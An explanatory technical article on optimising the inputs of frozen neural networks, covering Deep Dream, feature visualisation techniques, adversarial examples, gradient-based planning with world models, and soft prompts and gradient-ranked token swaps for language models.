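# Optimising the inputs of a fixed neural network: Deep Dream, adversarial examples and planning

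## Background: changing the input while the network stays fixed

Input optimisation changes the input of a trained neural network in small steps until some number computed from the network becomes large (or small), while keeping the network's parameters fixed. Training instead changes the parameters and keeps the examples fixed. People have used input optimisation to make pictures, most famously the psychedelic Deep Dream images of 2015. It can also produce feature visualisations, which are images that strongly activate one chosen part of a network and so give researchers a hint of what that part responds to. Others use it to build adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough that the network gives a wrong output. If a network predicts the results of actions, the same procedure can be used for planning, by adjusting a sequence of actions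 until the network predicts a better result.

The mechanics hardly differ between these uses. A tiny change to a photograph can produce a confident wrong label, so an odd sequence of actions can in principle produce a confident wrong prediction, in which case the plan works only inside the model.

### Layers, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input list holds the brightness of every pixel in each colour, and the output list holds one score per class ("banana", "desktop computer"). Layers of units connect the two. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with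 zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer form the input to the next. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the Google post that introduced Deep Dream, gives the typical depth as 10 to 30 layers, with early layers responding to edges or corners and the last few to whole buildings or trees. A feature is anything in the input that a unit, or a combination of units in a layer, responds to.

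Training sets a network's weights using a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases and everything else stays fixed. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each entry from its weight, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Gradient ascent adds the multiple instead, and is used to increase a number rather than reduce it.

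Networks can have millions of weights, so working out each entry separately would take far too long. Backpropagation gets them all in one sweep. It runs the network forward, stores the activations, and then applies the chain rule from the output back towards the input, one layer at a time. Take a layer with weight matrix W, input x and sums z = Wx + b, and write δ for the gradient of the final number with respect to z. Two products follow:

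- the gradient with respect to the weights is δxᵀ;
- the gradient with respect to the layer's input is Wᵀδ.

Training uses the first product to update the layer's weights and the second, Wᵀδ, to carry the calculation down to the layer below. The first layer has only the input below it, so training does not use Wᵀδ there. Input optimisation uses this quantity, the input gradient, and does not use the weight gradients.

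Lewis (1988) argued in *Creation By Refinement* that any learning method that can compute gradients for weights can also compute them for inputs, because we can treat each input as a weight attached to a "virtual input" whose value never changes.

The input gradient is informative even before it is used to change the image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of one class's score with respect to the pixels of a photograph and displayed the size of each entry as a map. Large entries mark the pixels where a small change alters the score most, and these often lie on the object. Computing the map takes a single backward pass. Input optimisation uses the gradient to change the pixels, computes a new gradient at the resulting image, and repeats. Each step needs a new gradient because the network is not linear, so the old one is accurate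 only near the previous image.

### A network with two units

A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
f = h₁ − 0.5·h₂

At the input (1, 1), the first unit has activation 1 and the second has activation 2, so f = 1 − 0.5·2 = 0. Both sums are positive, so both ReLUs have slope 1, and δ is (1, −0.5), the two weights in the formula for f. The input x₁ enters the first unit with weight 2 and the second with weight 1, so its gradient is 2·1 + 1·(−0.5) = 1.5. For x₂, the same sum is (−1)·1 + 1·(−0.5) = −1.5. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ therefore increases f. A gradient step of size 0.1 leaves the weights unchanged and moves the input to (1.15, 0.85), where h₁ = 1.45, h₂ is still 2, and f = 0.45.

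Along this direction h₂ stays at 2 while h₁ grows without limit, so every further step adds another 0.45 to f. After a hundred steps the input is (16, −14) and f is 45. If the training data had all lain between 0 and 1, that input would be far out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and we could learn very little from the large value of f about the inputs that the network was built for.

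Even with the same weights and objective, the best input depends on the constraint. If both numbers must stay between 0 and 1, as pixel brightness might, the best input is (1, 0), with f = 1.5. If the input vector must keep its starting length of √2, the best input is (1, −1), with f = 3. If each number can move by at most 0.1 from its starting value, the best input is (1.1, 0.9), which is close to the starting input and gives f = 0.3. This last limit is called a perturbation budget, usually written ε, and constraints of this kind make adversarial examples look inconspicuous.

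### The general recipe

Besides a frozen network (one whose weights no longer change), an input optimisation needs an objective, which is the number to raise or lower, and a variable, which is whatever may move. Somebody also has to choose a starting point, a constraint or prior that keeps the result within bounds or near realistic inputs, an optimiser that turns gradients into steps, and a rule for stopping. Fleuret, in *Optimizing inputs*, a set of lecture slides, writes the core of it as

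x* = argmax f(x; w) − h(x),

where w stands for the fixed weights and h is a penalty that grows as x becomes less realistic. Each step adds to x a small multiple η of the gradient of f − h with respect to x.

The code for this is short. One of Fleuret's examples starts from faint random noise and takes 250 steps to increase a standard image classifier's "paper towel" score minus a penalty on fine detail. A second example starts from a photograph, drops the penalty, and raises the classifier's loss on the label it first gave. Fifteen plain gradient steps change the label of a correctly recognised Weimaraner (a breed of dog) to "sundial", while altering the image by about 1% of its norm. Following the gradient matters here, since 1,000 random changes, each twice that size, left the label unchanged.

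Without a penalty on fine detail, Fleuret's images for "bathtub" and "lipstick" came out as high-frequency patterns that resemble neither. A classifier learns how probable a label is given an image, not how probable an image is given the label. Fleuret illustrates the difference with human height. A person three metres tall would be more likely to be a man than a person two metres tall, but a three-metre man is atypical and hardly possible. An optimiser that raises the probability of "man" without limit therefore moves towards unrealistic heights.

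The choice of objective also matters. Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's raw score rather than its probability, because the probability also rises when the scores of all the other classes fall, and maximising it gave less distinct images. An objective can also be too flat for gradient ascent. Thrun, Möller and Linden had this problem in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990), where the task was to balance a pole on a cart and the reward had only two values. The better their network fitted this reward, the smaller its gradient became. They trained a second, smoother network on the same data to provide gradients and used the accurate network for predictions.

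The ingredients vary across three published procedures. *Deep Dream* is a code example from the Keras programming library. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. For plans, the objective below is the basic problem that Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) state, before modifying it, in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*. A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The start and stopping rule for plans come from Thrun, Möller and Linden.

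| | Deep Dream | Adversarial example | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen function | Image classifier, up to some chosen middle layers | Image classifier with its loss | World model, applied once per action |
| Objective | Raise the weighted activations of those layers | Lower the loss for a chosen wrong label, plus a charge for the size of the change | Lower the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal |
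| Variable | The pixels | The change added to the pixels | The sequence of actions |
| Starting point | A photograph | A correctly classified image | A first plan, from a rule of thumb or a second network |
| Constraint or prior | The photographic start and a short run | Smallest change that works; pixel values between 0 and 1 | None on the actions in the basic form |
| Optimiser | Gradient ascent, step size 0.01 | L-BFGS, a gradient method that also estimates curvature | Gradient descent |
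| Stopping rule | 20 steps at each of 3 image sizes | The classifier gives the chosen label | A fixed number of steps, or no further improvement |
| Source | Keras | Szegedy and colleagues | Psenka and colleagues; Thrun and colleagues |

The worrying entry is the constraint on the plan, because basic planning by gradient descent has no equivalent of Fleuret's penalty h. The two-unit network gives some idea of what an optimiser can do without such a penalty.

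### Separate beginnings

The uses in the table developed largely independently. Lewis came to the idea from computer music, believing that the rules of composition are too fuzzy to write down as an algorithm. In the 1988 experiment, a network of about 7,300 weights learned to reproduce judgements of whether each of thirty hand-made five-note melodies was well formed. Lewis then fixed the weights and used gradient descent to refine a random "creation" until the network classified it as well formed. The new melodies moved mostly by single steps and by the intervals of a triad, as the good training examples did, but they lacked the common pattern of beginning and ending on the same note. Lewis acknowledged that an ordinary probabilistic method could have done as well. In *Shape and Texture Generation by Neural Network Creation Paradigm* (1991), Lewis applied the method to images.

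Lewis also described a weakness that the technique still has: many inputs can receive the same judgement, and some of them are bad. A network that had learned exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, correctly gave "true" at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but also gave it almost everywhere on the diagonal between them. Lewis's remedy was to add the unwanted inputs to the training set with a proper judgement and train again. Szegedy and colleagues tried a similar remedy with adversarial examples a quarter of a century later.

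Thrun and colleagues do not cite Lewis in their planning work. Their main test was a simulated robot arm that had to reach a rolling ball. An arm that only reduces its distance to the ball at each moment trails behind it. The arm intercepted the ball when they used a world model to predict four steps ahead and improved the plan with nine rounds of gradient descent. They then changed the objective so that the arm should approach from above, and it did, with more iterations but no retraining. Input optimisation is attractive for control partly because a new goal needs only a new objective.

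Visualisation had a different aim, which was to find out what the units in a network's deeper layers compute. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) started with random pixels and used gradient ascent to increase one unit's activation, rescaling the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples. They called this activation maximisation, and the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits them with posing the problem. To their surprise, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. However, their networks were small and trained on handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, so the finding may not generalise far.

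Two papers of December 2013 applied the method to large image classifiers. Simonyan and colleagues, who built on Erhan's work, started from a blank image and maximised the score of a chosen class minus a penalty on the image's squared norm. This produced pictures with recognisable parts of objects from that class. Szegedy and colleagues, including Erhan, started from real photographs and produced pictures that looked unchanged but that the classifier labelled "ostrich". They coined the name "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

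Deep Dream followed in June 2015. Mordvintsev and colleagues had been trying to generate an image of a banana from random noise, and reported that this works poorly unless a prior makes neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in natural images. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected, which produced the pictures that made the method famous. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) reports that the released code grew into a small art movement, while the original research on what individual neurons do continued.

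Researchers took longer to connect planning with Deep Dream and adversarial examples. Psenka and colleagues treat the intermediate states of a plan as variables alongside the actions. They found that a tiny change to a state along its gradient could make their world model predict reaching a distant goal in a single step, and they compare this directly with the adversarial images of 2013.

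## Making a Deep Dream image or a feature visualisation

Google released the code for Deep Dream in July 2015, a few weeks after the first pictures. In its announcement, *DeepDream*, Google Research invited people to supply their own photographs and choose which layers to enhance. The code is a short notebook called *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, which uses GoogLeNet as its frozen network. GoogLeNet is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes of object.

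### The Deep Dream procedure

With the notebook's default settings, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a layer. The default is one in the middle of GoogLeNet. Earlier layers produce strokes and textures, and later ones produce parts of objects or whole objects.
2. Make copies of the photograph at four sizes, called octaves, each 1.4 times smaller than the last. A photograph 1,024 pixels wide has a smallest copy about 373 pixels wide, and the work starts there.
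3. Shift the image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction, and wrap whatever falls off one edge round to the other.
4. Run the network as far as the chosen layer. The objective is half the squared norm of the layer's activations, ½‖a‖², which is half the sum of their squares. Backpropagate to get its gradient g with respect to the pixels.
5. Add 1.5·g / mean(|g|) to the image. Dividing by the mean size of the gradient makes the average pixel change by 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 255, whichever layer is in use.
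6. Undo the shift and cut off any pixel values outside the valid range. Repeat steps 3 to 6 ten times.
7. Subtract the small copy of the photograph from the result, which leaves only the pattern that the ascent has added. Enlarge this pattern to the next size, add it to the photograph at that size, and return to step 3.

The subtraction in step 7 keeps the photograph sharp. If the code enlarged the whole picture at every octave, the original would get blurrier each time. Keras instead calculates the lost detail directly. It shrinks the original, enlarges it again, subtracts the result from the original and adds the difference to the dream. TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial leaves this out and simply resizes the picture.

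The three versions also differ in their objectives. The TensorFlow version uses the mean of the activations and divides the gradient by its standard deviation. The Keras version uses the mean of the squared activations in four layers, gives the deeper layers more weight, and ignores a two-unit border around each layer to avoid edge artefacts.

Deep Dream uses octaves because a single scale gives poor pictures. The TensorFlow tutorial lists three faults in its single-scale version: the output is noisy, the resolution is low, and the patterns all seem to have the same granularity. A unit in a given layer responds to a patch of roughly fixed size in pixels. When the image is small, that patch covers much of the scene, so the ascent draws large shapes, and at later octaves it fills them with smaller ones. In the Keras example's log, the objective rises from 0.45 to 5.69 in twenty steps at the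 smallest size, drops to 1.11 when the picture is enlarged, and then climbs to 8.30. It probably drops because the enlarged patterns are blurred and too big for the units they excited before.

Calculating the gradient for a very large image all at once takes too much memory. TensorFlow's solution is to calculate the gradient one tile at a time, shifting the image by a new random amount before each step so that the seams between tiles don't stay in the same place.

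### Why the layer's own detections grow

The derivative of ½‖a‖² with respect to any one activation is that activation itself, so a unit with activation 4 gets four times as much weight in the gradient as a unit with activation 1, and a unit at zero contributes nothing. Each step therefore changes the pixels mostly to strengthen the features the layer already detects most strongly, and as those activations grow, they get still more weight at the next step. With the mean as the objective, all active units have equal weight, so this bias is weaker, but a ReLU unit at zero still passes no gradient.

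Mordvintsev and colleagues illustrated this with clouds. If a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the ascent makes it more like a bird, the network then detects the bird more strongly, and after enough steps a detailed bird appears. Their network was trained mostly on images of animals, so the sky filled with animals, including mixtures they called the "Pig-Snail" and the "Dog-Fish". The shapes that appeared also depended on the photograph. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees became buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves.

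Feeding the output back in can remove the photograph's influence. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* repeats the whole procedure a hundred times, zooming in by 5% after each round. After some rounds the original sky no longer matters, and random noise would work equally well as a starting image. Certain patterns keep coming back, which the notebook describes as a hint of "basins of attraction", regions from which the ascent always ends in the same place. The notebook also shows how to steer the result with a second picture, called a guide. The objective rewards each position in the dream for having activations that match those at the most similar position in the guide. A guide picture of flowers produces flower-like patterns without any retraining.

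The best-known finding in the 2015 post came from maximising the score for a class instead of the activations of a layer. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The optimiser had worked properly, and the odd images were evidence about the training data.

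### Choosing the objective

The main guide to making such images is still Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017). In a convolutional network such as GoogLeNet, each layer applies the same set of small filters at every position of the image. One filter's responses over all positions make up a channel. We can maximise the response of one neuron (one filter at one position) or of a whole channel. Maximising a channel usually fills the image with copies of the same motif. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their images.

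The objective can also be a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of its units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualises concept activation vectors, which are directions that separate images containing some concept from images without it. For a direction v and activations f(x), it maximises

f(x)·v / ‖f(x)‖.

The division prevents the optimiser from raising the score just by making every activation larger. Vectors from an ordinary classifier produced images of boats with a lot of water and cars with a lot of road. Vectors trained with segmented images, which mark the object's position, produced less background.

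It is not obvious which directions to visualise. Olah and colleagues found that images of random directions often look meaningful, but less often than images of single units. Several recent papers take their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a long list. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) did this for a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures. The photographs that activated one feature had nothing visible in common, but the optimised images consistently showed diagonal compositions, whatever the random start.

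For a whole class there is a choice between the raw score, or logit, and the probability after the softmax, the function that converts all the scores into probabilities adding up to 1. Like Simonyan and colleagues, Olah and colleagues got better images from logits. They were unsure whether the trouble with probabilities is the suppression of competing classes or simply that the softmax is harder to optimise through. The derivatives make both explanations plausible. If pₖ is the probability of class k and sⱼ is the score of class j, then

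∂pₖ/∂sₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ) and ∂pₖ/∂sⱼ = −pₖpⱼ for every other class j.

The second expression means that lowering the other classes' scores also raises pₖ. The first is very small when pₖ is close to 0 or 1. If 1,000 classes are equally likely, as we might expect for an image of noise, it is about 0.001.

### Choosing the start, and getting more than one picture

When the optimisation starts from noise, everything in the final image comes from the network and the prior. Starting from a photograph is easier, because the image already looks like something the network was trained on, but part of the result then comes from the photograph. *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, a set of worked trials, first used a small flower classifier to try to turn noise into a daisy. The classifier gave "daisy" a high score, but the image showed no daisy. The next trials used the same classifier but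 started from real flower photographs, and used only the sign of each gradient entry to keep the steps even. With "tulip" as the target, the optimisation added a base and stalk to a light patch in a field of sunflowers.

Different starting noise can also lead to different pictures. In a later trial with a larger network, some starting images for "tractor" produced a tyre tread, while others produced the side of a wheel or the smokestack. The pictures for "keyboard" always showed the layout of the keys without the letters.

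A single picture can therefore mislead, even if it is a good one. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then optimised several images together and added a term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit also suggested that it responds to fur texture, since they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

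Their diversity term uses the Gram matrix of a layer. Its entry Gᵢⱼ is the sum, over all positions, of the product of channels i and j, so it records which channels are active together but not where. The term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of every pair of images. Moving the same dog's head to another corner barely changes the Gram matrix, so the optimiser has to change what is in the picture. The term can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes. With the term, the images for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars, and no single description seems to fit all of them.

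### Why plain ascent gives noise

The high-frequency patterns that Fleuret got without a penalty are typical of gradient ascent on raw pixels. Lowering the learning rate does not remove them. Olah and colleagues report that a long enough run also shows some of what the unit really detects, but the noise obscures it.

They say they don't fully understand the cause, but part of it seems to be the way networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. A strided convolution moves its filter two or more pixels at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, then along any row every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter and the pixels in between fall under only one. In the backward pass, the gradient is a sum of two terms at the pixels covered twice and a single term at the others. Max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small block,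 sends the block's whole gradient to a single pixel. Both operations put a checkerboard pattern into the gradient, and because the grid stays in the same place, every step adds to it.

This explains why shifting the image by a few pixels helps so much. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the patterns are closely related to adversarial examples and are weaker in networks trained to resist them.

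### Penalties, blur and random transformations

The oldest remedies go after high frequencies directly. *SALVE* (2025), which visualises sparse-autoencoder features, maximises

φ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x),

where φ is the feature's activation, the second term discourages large pixel values, and TV is the total variation. A common form of total variation adds up the absolute differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. A checkerboard has a very high total variation, and a flat area has none.

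Blurring the image after each step has much the same effect. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights proportional to exp(−(u² + v²)/2σ²) at a horizontal distance u and a vertical distance v. This shrinks finer, higher-frequency waves in the picture more than coarse ones. Olah and colleagues note that it is equivalent to a penalty that grows with frequency.

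Both remedies add an assumption that images are smooth, which suppresses real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages only over neighbours of similar colour, preserves more of the edges. *Image Generation with Classification Models I* blurred the image for the first three quarters of the steps and then stopped, so that general shapes could form before details. The resulting images of ants and badgers were recognisable but rather dim, because small spikes of brightness remained after the blurring and made the rest of the image dark by comparison. Adjusting the brightness and contrast afterwards corrected this.

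Random transformations work in a different way. Instead of f(x), the optimiser raises the average of f(τ(x)) over random transformations τ, such as small shifts, rotations and changes of size. A pattern that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid loses its effect after a shift of one pixel, so its contributions tend to cancel over many steps, while an eye or a wheel still works a few pixels away. At each step Olah and colleagues

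- pad the image by 16 pixels,
- shift it by up to 16 pixels,
- rescale it by up to 5%,
- rotate it by up to 5 degrees,
- shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding.

They run 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) followed their approach, with 512 steps and eight images per filter, to inspect a network that counts bacterial colonies.

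Transformations add the assumption that a feature survives small movements. This is reasonable for most objects, but a unit that depends on exact alignment will look weaker than it is. Bugs can also distort the image. In *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, pictures slid steadily from the top left towards the bottom right because nearest-neighbour resizing chose the upper-left pixel whenever several were equally close. Bilinear resizing, which averages the neighbours, removes the drift.

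### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, and the Fourier transform F finds the size and position of each wave. Olah and colleagues optimise a list z of wave coefficients and compute the image from it:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z).

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the fixed weights w are large for low frequencies and small for high ones. Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies, so with these weights, a change of a given size is about equally ordinary in any coefficient. Colours are treated similarly, using new coordinates chosen to remove the correlations between red, green and blue measured in the training images.

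A change of coordinates might seem to do nothing, since every image remains available. It does change the direction of each step. Write the relation as x = Az for some matrix A, and let g be the gradient with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀg, so a step of size η moves the image by

ηAAᵀg

instead of ηg. If w falls in proportion to frequency, a wave ten times finer moves a hundred times more slowly under plain gradient ascent. (Adam evens out the steps in z, so the difference is closer to ten times.) The highest peaks of the objective are still where they were, but the optimiser reaches the smooth ones first. Optimisers call this preconditioning.

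The method favours the typical frequencies and colours of photographs but does not require them. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the ascent or also changes where it ends. Their runs never fully converged, and the images kept improving slowly as the number of steps grew exponentially.

### Searching inside a generator

A much stronger prior is a second network that has learned to make realistic images. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the generator from a generative adversarial network, in which one network is trained to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. The generator G turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image, which the classifier f then scores. The optimiser changes only z to maximise f(G(z)), using the gradient passed back through the frozen classifier and then the frozen generator. This avoids the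 problem of pixel noise because G rarely produces any.

*DEXTER* (2025) similarly optimises a prompt for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, so that the resulting image excites chosen neurons of a frozen classifier.

These pictures are the most realistic, but they also contain the most material from outside the network being visualised. Suppose a unit responds to a curved yellow shape and the generator returns a complete banana on a table. The table, the stem and the lighting may all come from the generator's training data. Olah and colleagues raise this problem, and I know of no way to tell from the picture alone what the unit responds to and what the generator added.

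### Larger networks and vision transformers

The Fourier method works on older convolutional networks but does badly on newer ones. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information at every layer. It has no filters sliding over the image, so it has no channels of the kind found in a convolutional network. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) picks one position in the list, combines the values at that position across all tokens, and treats the result as a channel.

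The noise is harder to deal with. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made Fourier visualisations for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer and averaged their frequency spectra. The images had far more energy in high frequencies than photographs do. The weights w only slow the growth of the high-frequency waves, and in these networks the gradient keeps strengthening them until they show in the image.

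Their method, MACO, removes the choice. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average r over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ)).

MACO optimises only the phase of an image's Fourier transform, which halves the number of variables. It can still produce recognisable objects because people recognise them mainly from phase. The only transformations it needs are random crops and a little added noise. When images were made for a vision transformer, six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 84% of the MACO images, against 25% to 62% of those made with the standard Fourier method.

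MACO imposes the average spectrum of photographs on every image, so the image for a unit that prefers fine stripes cannot have more fine detail than the average photograph. Fel and colleagues accept that an image may have to depart from this spectrum to show a network's spurious features. They also found a trade-off between realism and activation. When they removed the crops and then the noise, the class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real ones.

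Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match the activations of reference images instead of maximising activation. The reference images are either photographs of a class or the patches that most excite a unit, and the activations come from a few layers. For each channel, they sort the values from the reference images and those from the generated image, then adjust the generated image to reduce the squared difference between values of the same rank. An image with thirty copies of an eye has too many high values, which increases the loss, so the method discourages the repetition that spoils many visualisations. For units inside the network, they also weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the chosen unit, because features such as grass may be active in every picture of a bird without mattering to a unit that detects beaks.

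For images made from one large vision transformer, a separate image-and-text model named the right class for 68% of the VITAL images, 4% of the MACO images and 2% of the Fourier images. The figure for real photographs was 65%, so the VITAL images are, if anything, more typical of their classes than real photographs are. This is less surprising given that VITAL takes its target from photographs of the class. VITAL adds content from these reference images, so a property they share may appear in the picture even if the unit would respond just as well without it.

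Images optimised through recent transformers can still be very unnatural. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images through a 40-layer vision transformer and a second model that predicts activity in the human brain. Their images for the brain's face area raised that area's predicted activity about four times as much as a natural photograph of a face did. Separate tests are needed to find out whether such images help anyone predict what a network does.

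### Direct Ascent Synthesis

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) produce surprisingly coherent pictures without a generator. Their frozen network is CLIP, which was trained to turn images and captions into lists of 512 numbers, with similar lists for matching pairs. They adjust the image to increase the cosine similarity between its list and that of a caption, such as one describing a volcanic eruption in Iceland.

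They write the image as a sum of pictures of many sizes, from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, each enlarged to full size:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)).

The tanh keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The optimiser changes all the pictures Pᵣ at once, for 100 steps, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise. Three CLIP models supply the gradient, though one is enough. CLIP also responds to written words, so the optimiser tends to write the caption into the image. Fort and Whitaker discourage this by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight.

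Summing the component pictures has much the same effect as the Fourier weights. A broad patch of sky can grow in nearly all of them together, but a checkerboard one pixel wide can grow only in the finest. Coarse structure therefore changes faster, even though the finest picture could in principle hold any image. In the paper's comparison, optimising raw pixels gave adversarial noise, using shifts and several models gave some structure, and only the full method gave natural-looking scenes. The energy of the waves in the result falls as the inverse square of their frequency, as in photographs.

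Fort and Whitaker conclude that models trained only to recognise or match images contain rich knowledge of how to generate them. The pictures partly support this, since the appearance of a volcano, for example, could only have come from the model. But the smoothness across scales comes from summing images at different resolutions, and some of the polish comes from extra prompts about lighting and rendering. The evidence is selected samples and a frequency plot, with no standard score for image quality. Some CLIP models were also particularly bad generators, for no obvious reason.

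### Common faults and what to change

| Symptom | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine noise or a checkerboard | Unrestricted high frequencies; strides and pooling in the gradient | Random shifts with Fourier coordinates; fixed magnitudes for a vision transformer |
| Soft image without edges | Blur or total-variation penalty too strong | Bilateral filter, or no blur in the last quarter of the steps |
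| All patterns the same size | Ascent at one scale | Several octaves |
| Photograph gets blurrier at each octave | Enlarging discards detail | Add the lost detail back |
| Visible seams in a large image | Gradient computed in fixed tiles | New random shift before each step |
| Picture slides towards a corner | Nearest-neighbour resizing | Bilinear resizing |
| Dim picture with bright specks | Spikes in a few pixels | Adjust brightness and contrast afterwards |
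| High class probability but no visible object | Competing scores pushed down, or a flat softmax | Maximise the logit and add a prior |
| One motif repeated everywhere | Every copy raises the channel's total | Maximise a single neuron, or match the activations of real images |
| Only one aspect of a feature | One start, one maximum | Several starts or a diversity term |
| Written words in the picture | CLIP responds to text | Negative weight on a prompt about text |
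| Realistic scene with unexplained details | The generator supplied them | Repeat with a weaker prior and compare |
| Extra object, such as an arm on a dumbbell | The two occur together in the training data | Leave the optimiser alone and check the data |

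## Optimising text inputs to language models

Input optimisation for images relies on changing each pixel by a small amount, but text can't be changed by small amounts. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called the token's embedding. Everything after that lookup is differentiable, so backpropagation gives a gradient with respect to the embeddings, just as it does for pixels. But after one gradient step, the embedding no longer matches any row of the table, so it no longer represents a token.

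A made-up vocabulary of four tokens, with embeddings of two numbers each, shows the difficulty: grey (1, 0), red (1, 0.5), blue (2, 2) and green (−1, −1). Suppose that one position of a prompt holds grey, and that the loss depends on the embedding (a, b) at that position as

L = (ab − 1)².

The gradient is 2(ab − 1)·(b, a). The token grey has a loss of 1 and a gradient of (0, −2). A descent step of size 0.1 moves the embedding to (1, 0.2) and lowers the loss to 0.64, but the nearest token is still grey, so rounding to a real token undoes the step. A step of size 0.5 reaches (1, 1), where the loss is zero. The nearest token to that point is red, which has a loss of 0.25.

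Rounding optimised embeddings to the nearest tokens can remove much more of their effect in a real model. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites an earlier attempt on the language model BERT in which rounding could remove most of the effect. One way to avoid this is to keep the embeddings continuous and give up on words. The other is to keep to real tokens and use the gradient only to choose which ones to try.

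### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short list of vectors, each the size of a token embedding, placed in front of the embeddings of an ordinary text. The model M stays frozen, and gradient descent changes only these vectors p, to lower the average loss over a set of examples (x, y):

p* = argmin E[loss(M(p + x), y)],

where + means putting one sequence in front of the other. One soft prompt serves a whole task, whereas a Deep Dream run produces a single picture. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights. The frozen model then sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.4% accuracy, and news items into four topics with 88.1%.

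Soft prompts avoid rounding, but users can't type them into a text box, and they are hard to interpret.

### Ranking token swaps with the gradient

The other approach estimates how much the loss would change if one token replaced another. To first order, the change is

(e_new − e_old)·∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. A single forward and backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. Exact values for a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 600,000 forward passes.

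In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the estimate to find single-character changes that raise a classifier's loss. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item changed the label from World, at 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, at 95%. To make several changes, they used beam search, which keeps the best few partial sequences of changes at each step. Swapping whole words was harder because a swap such as "good" to "bad" changes the meaning of a review. With rules to preserve meaning, one or two word swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

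The four-token vocabulary shows how the estimate can mislead:

| Replace grey with | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| blue | −4 | +8 |
| red | −1 | −0.75 |
| green | +2 | −1 |

The estimate ranks blue first and green last, but blue raises the loss from 1 to 9, while green is the best token, with a loss of zero. Both are far from grey, where a straight-line approximation to a curved function is unreliable. The estimate is roughly right for red, which is close to grey.

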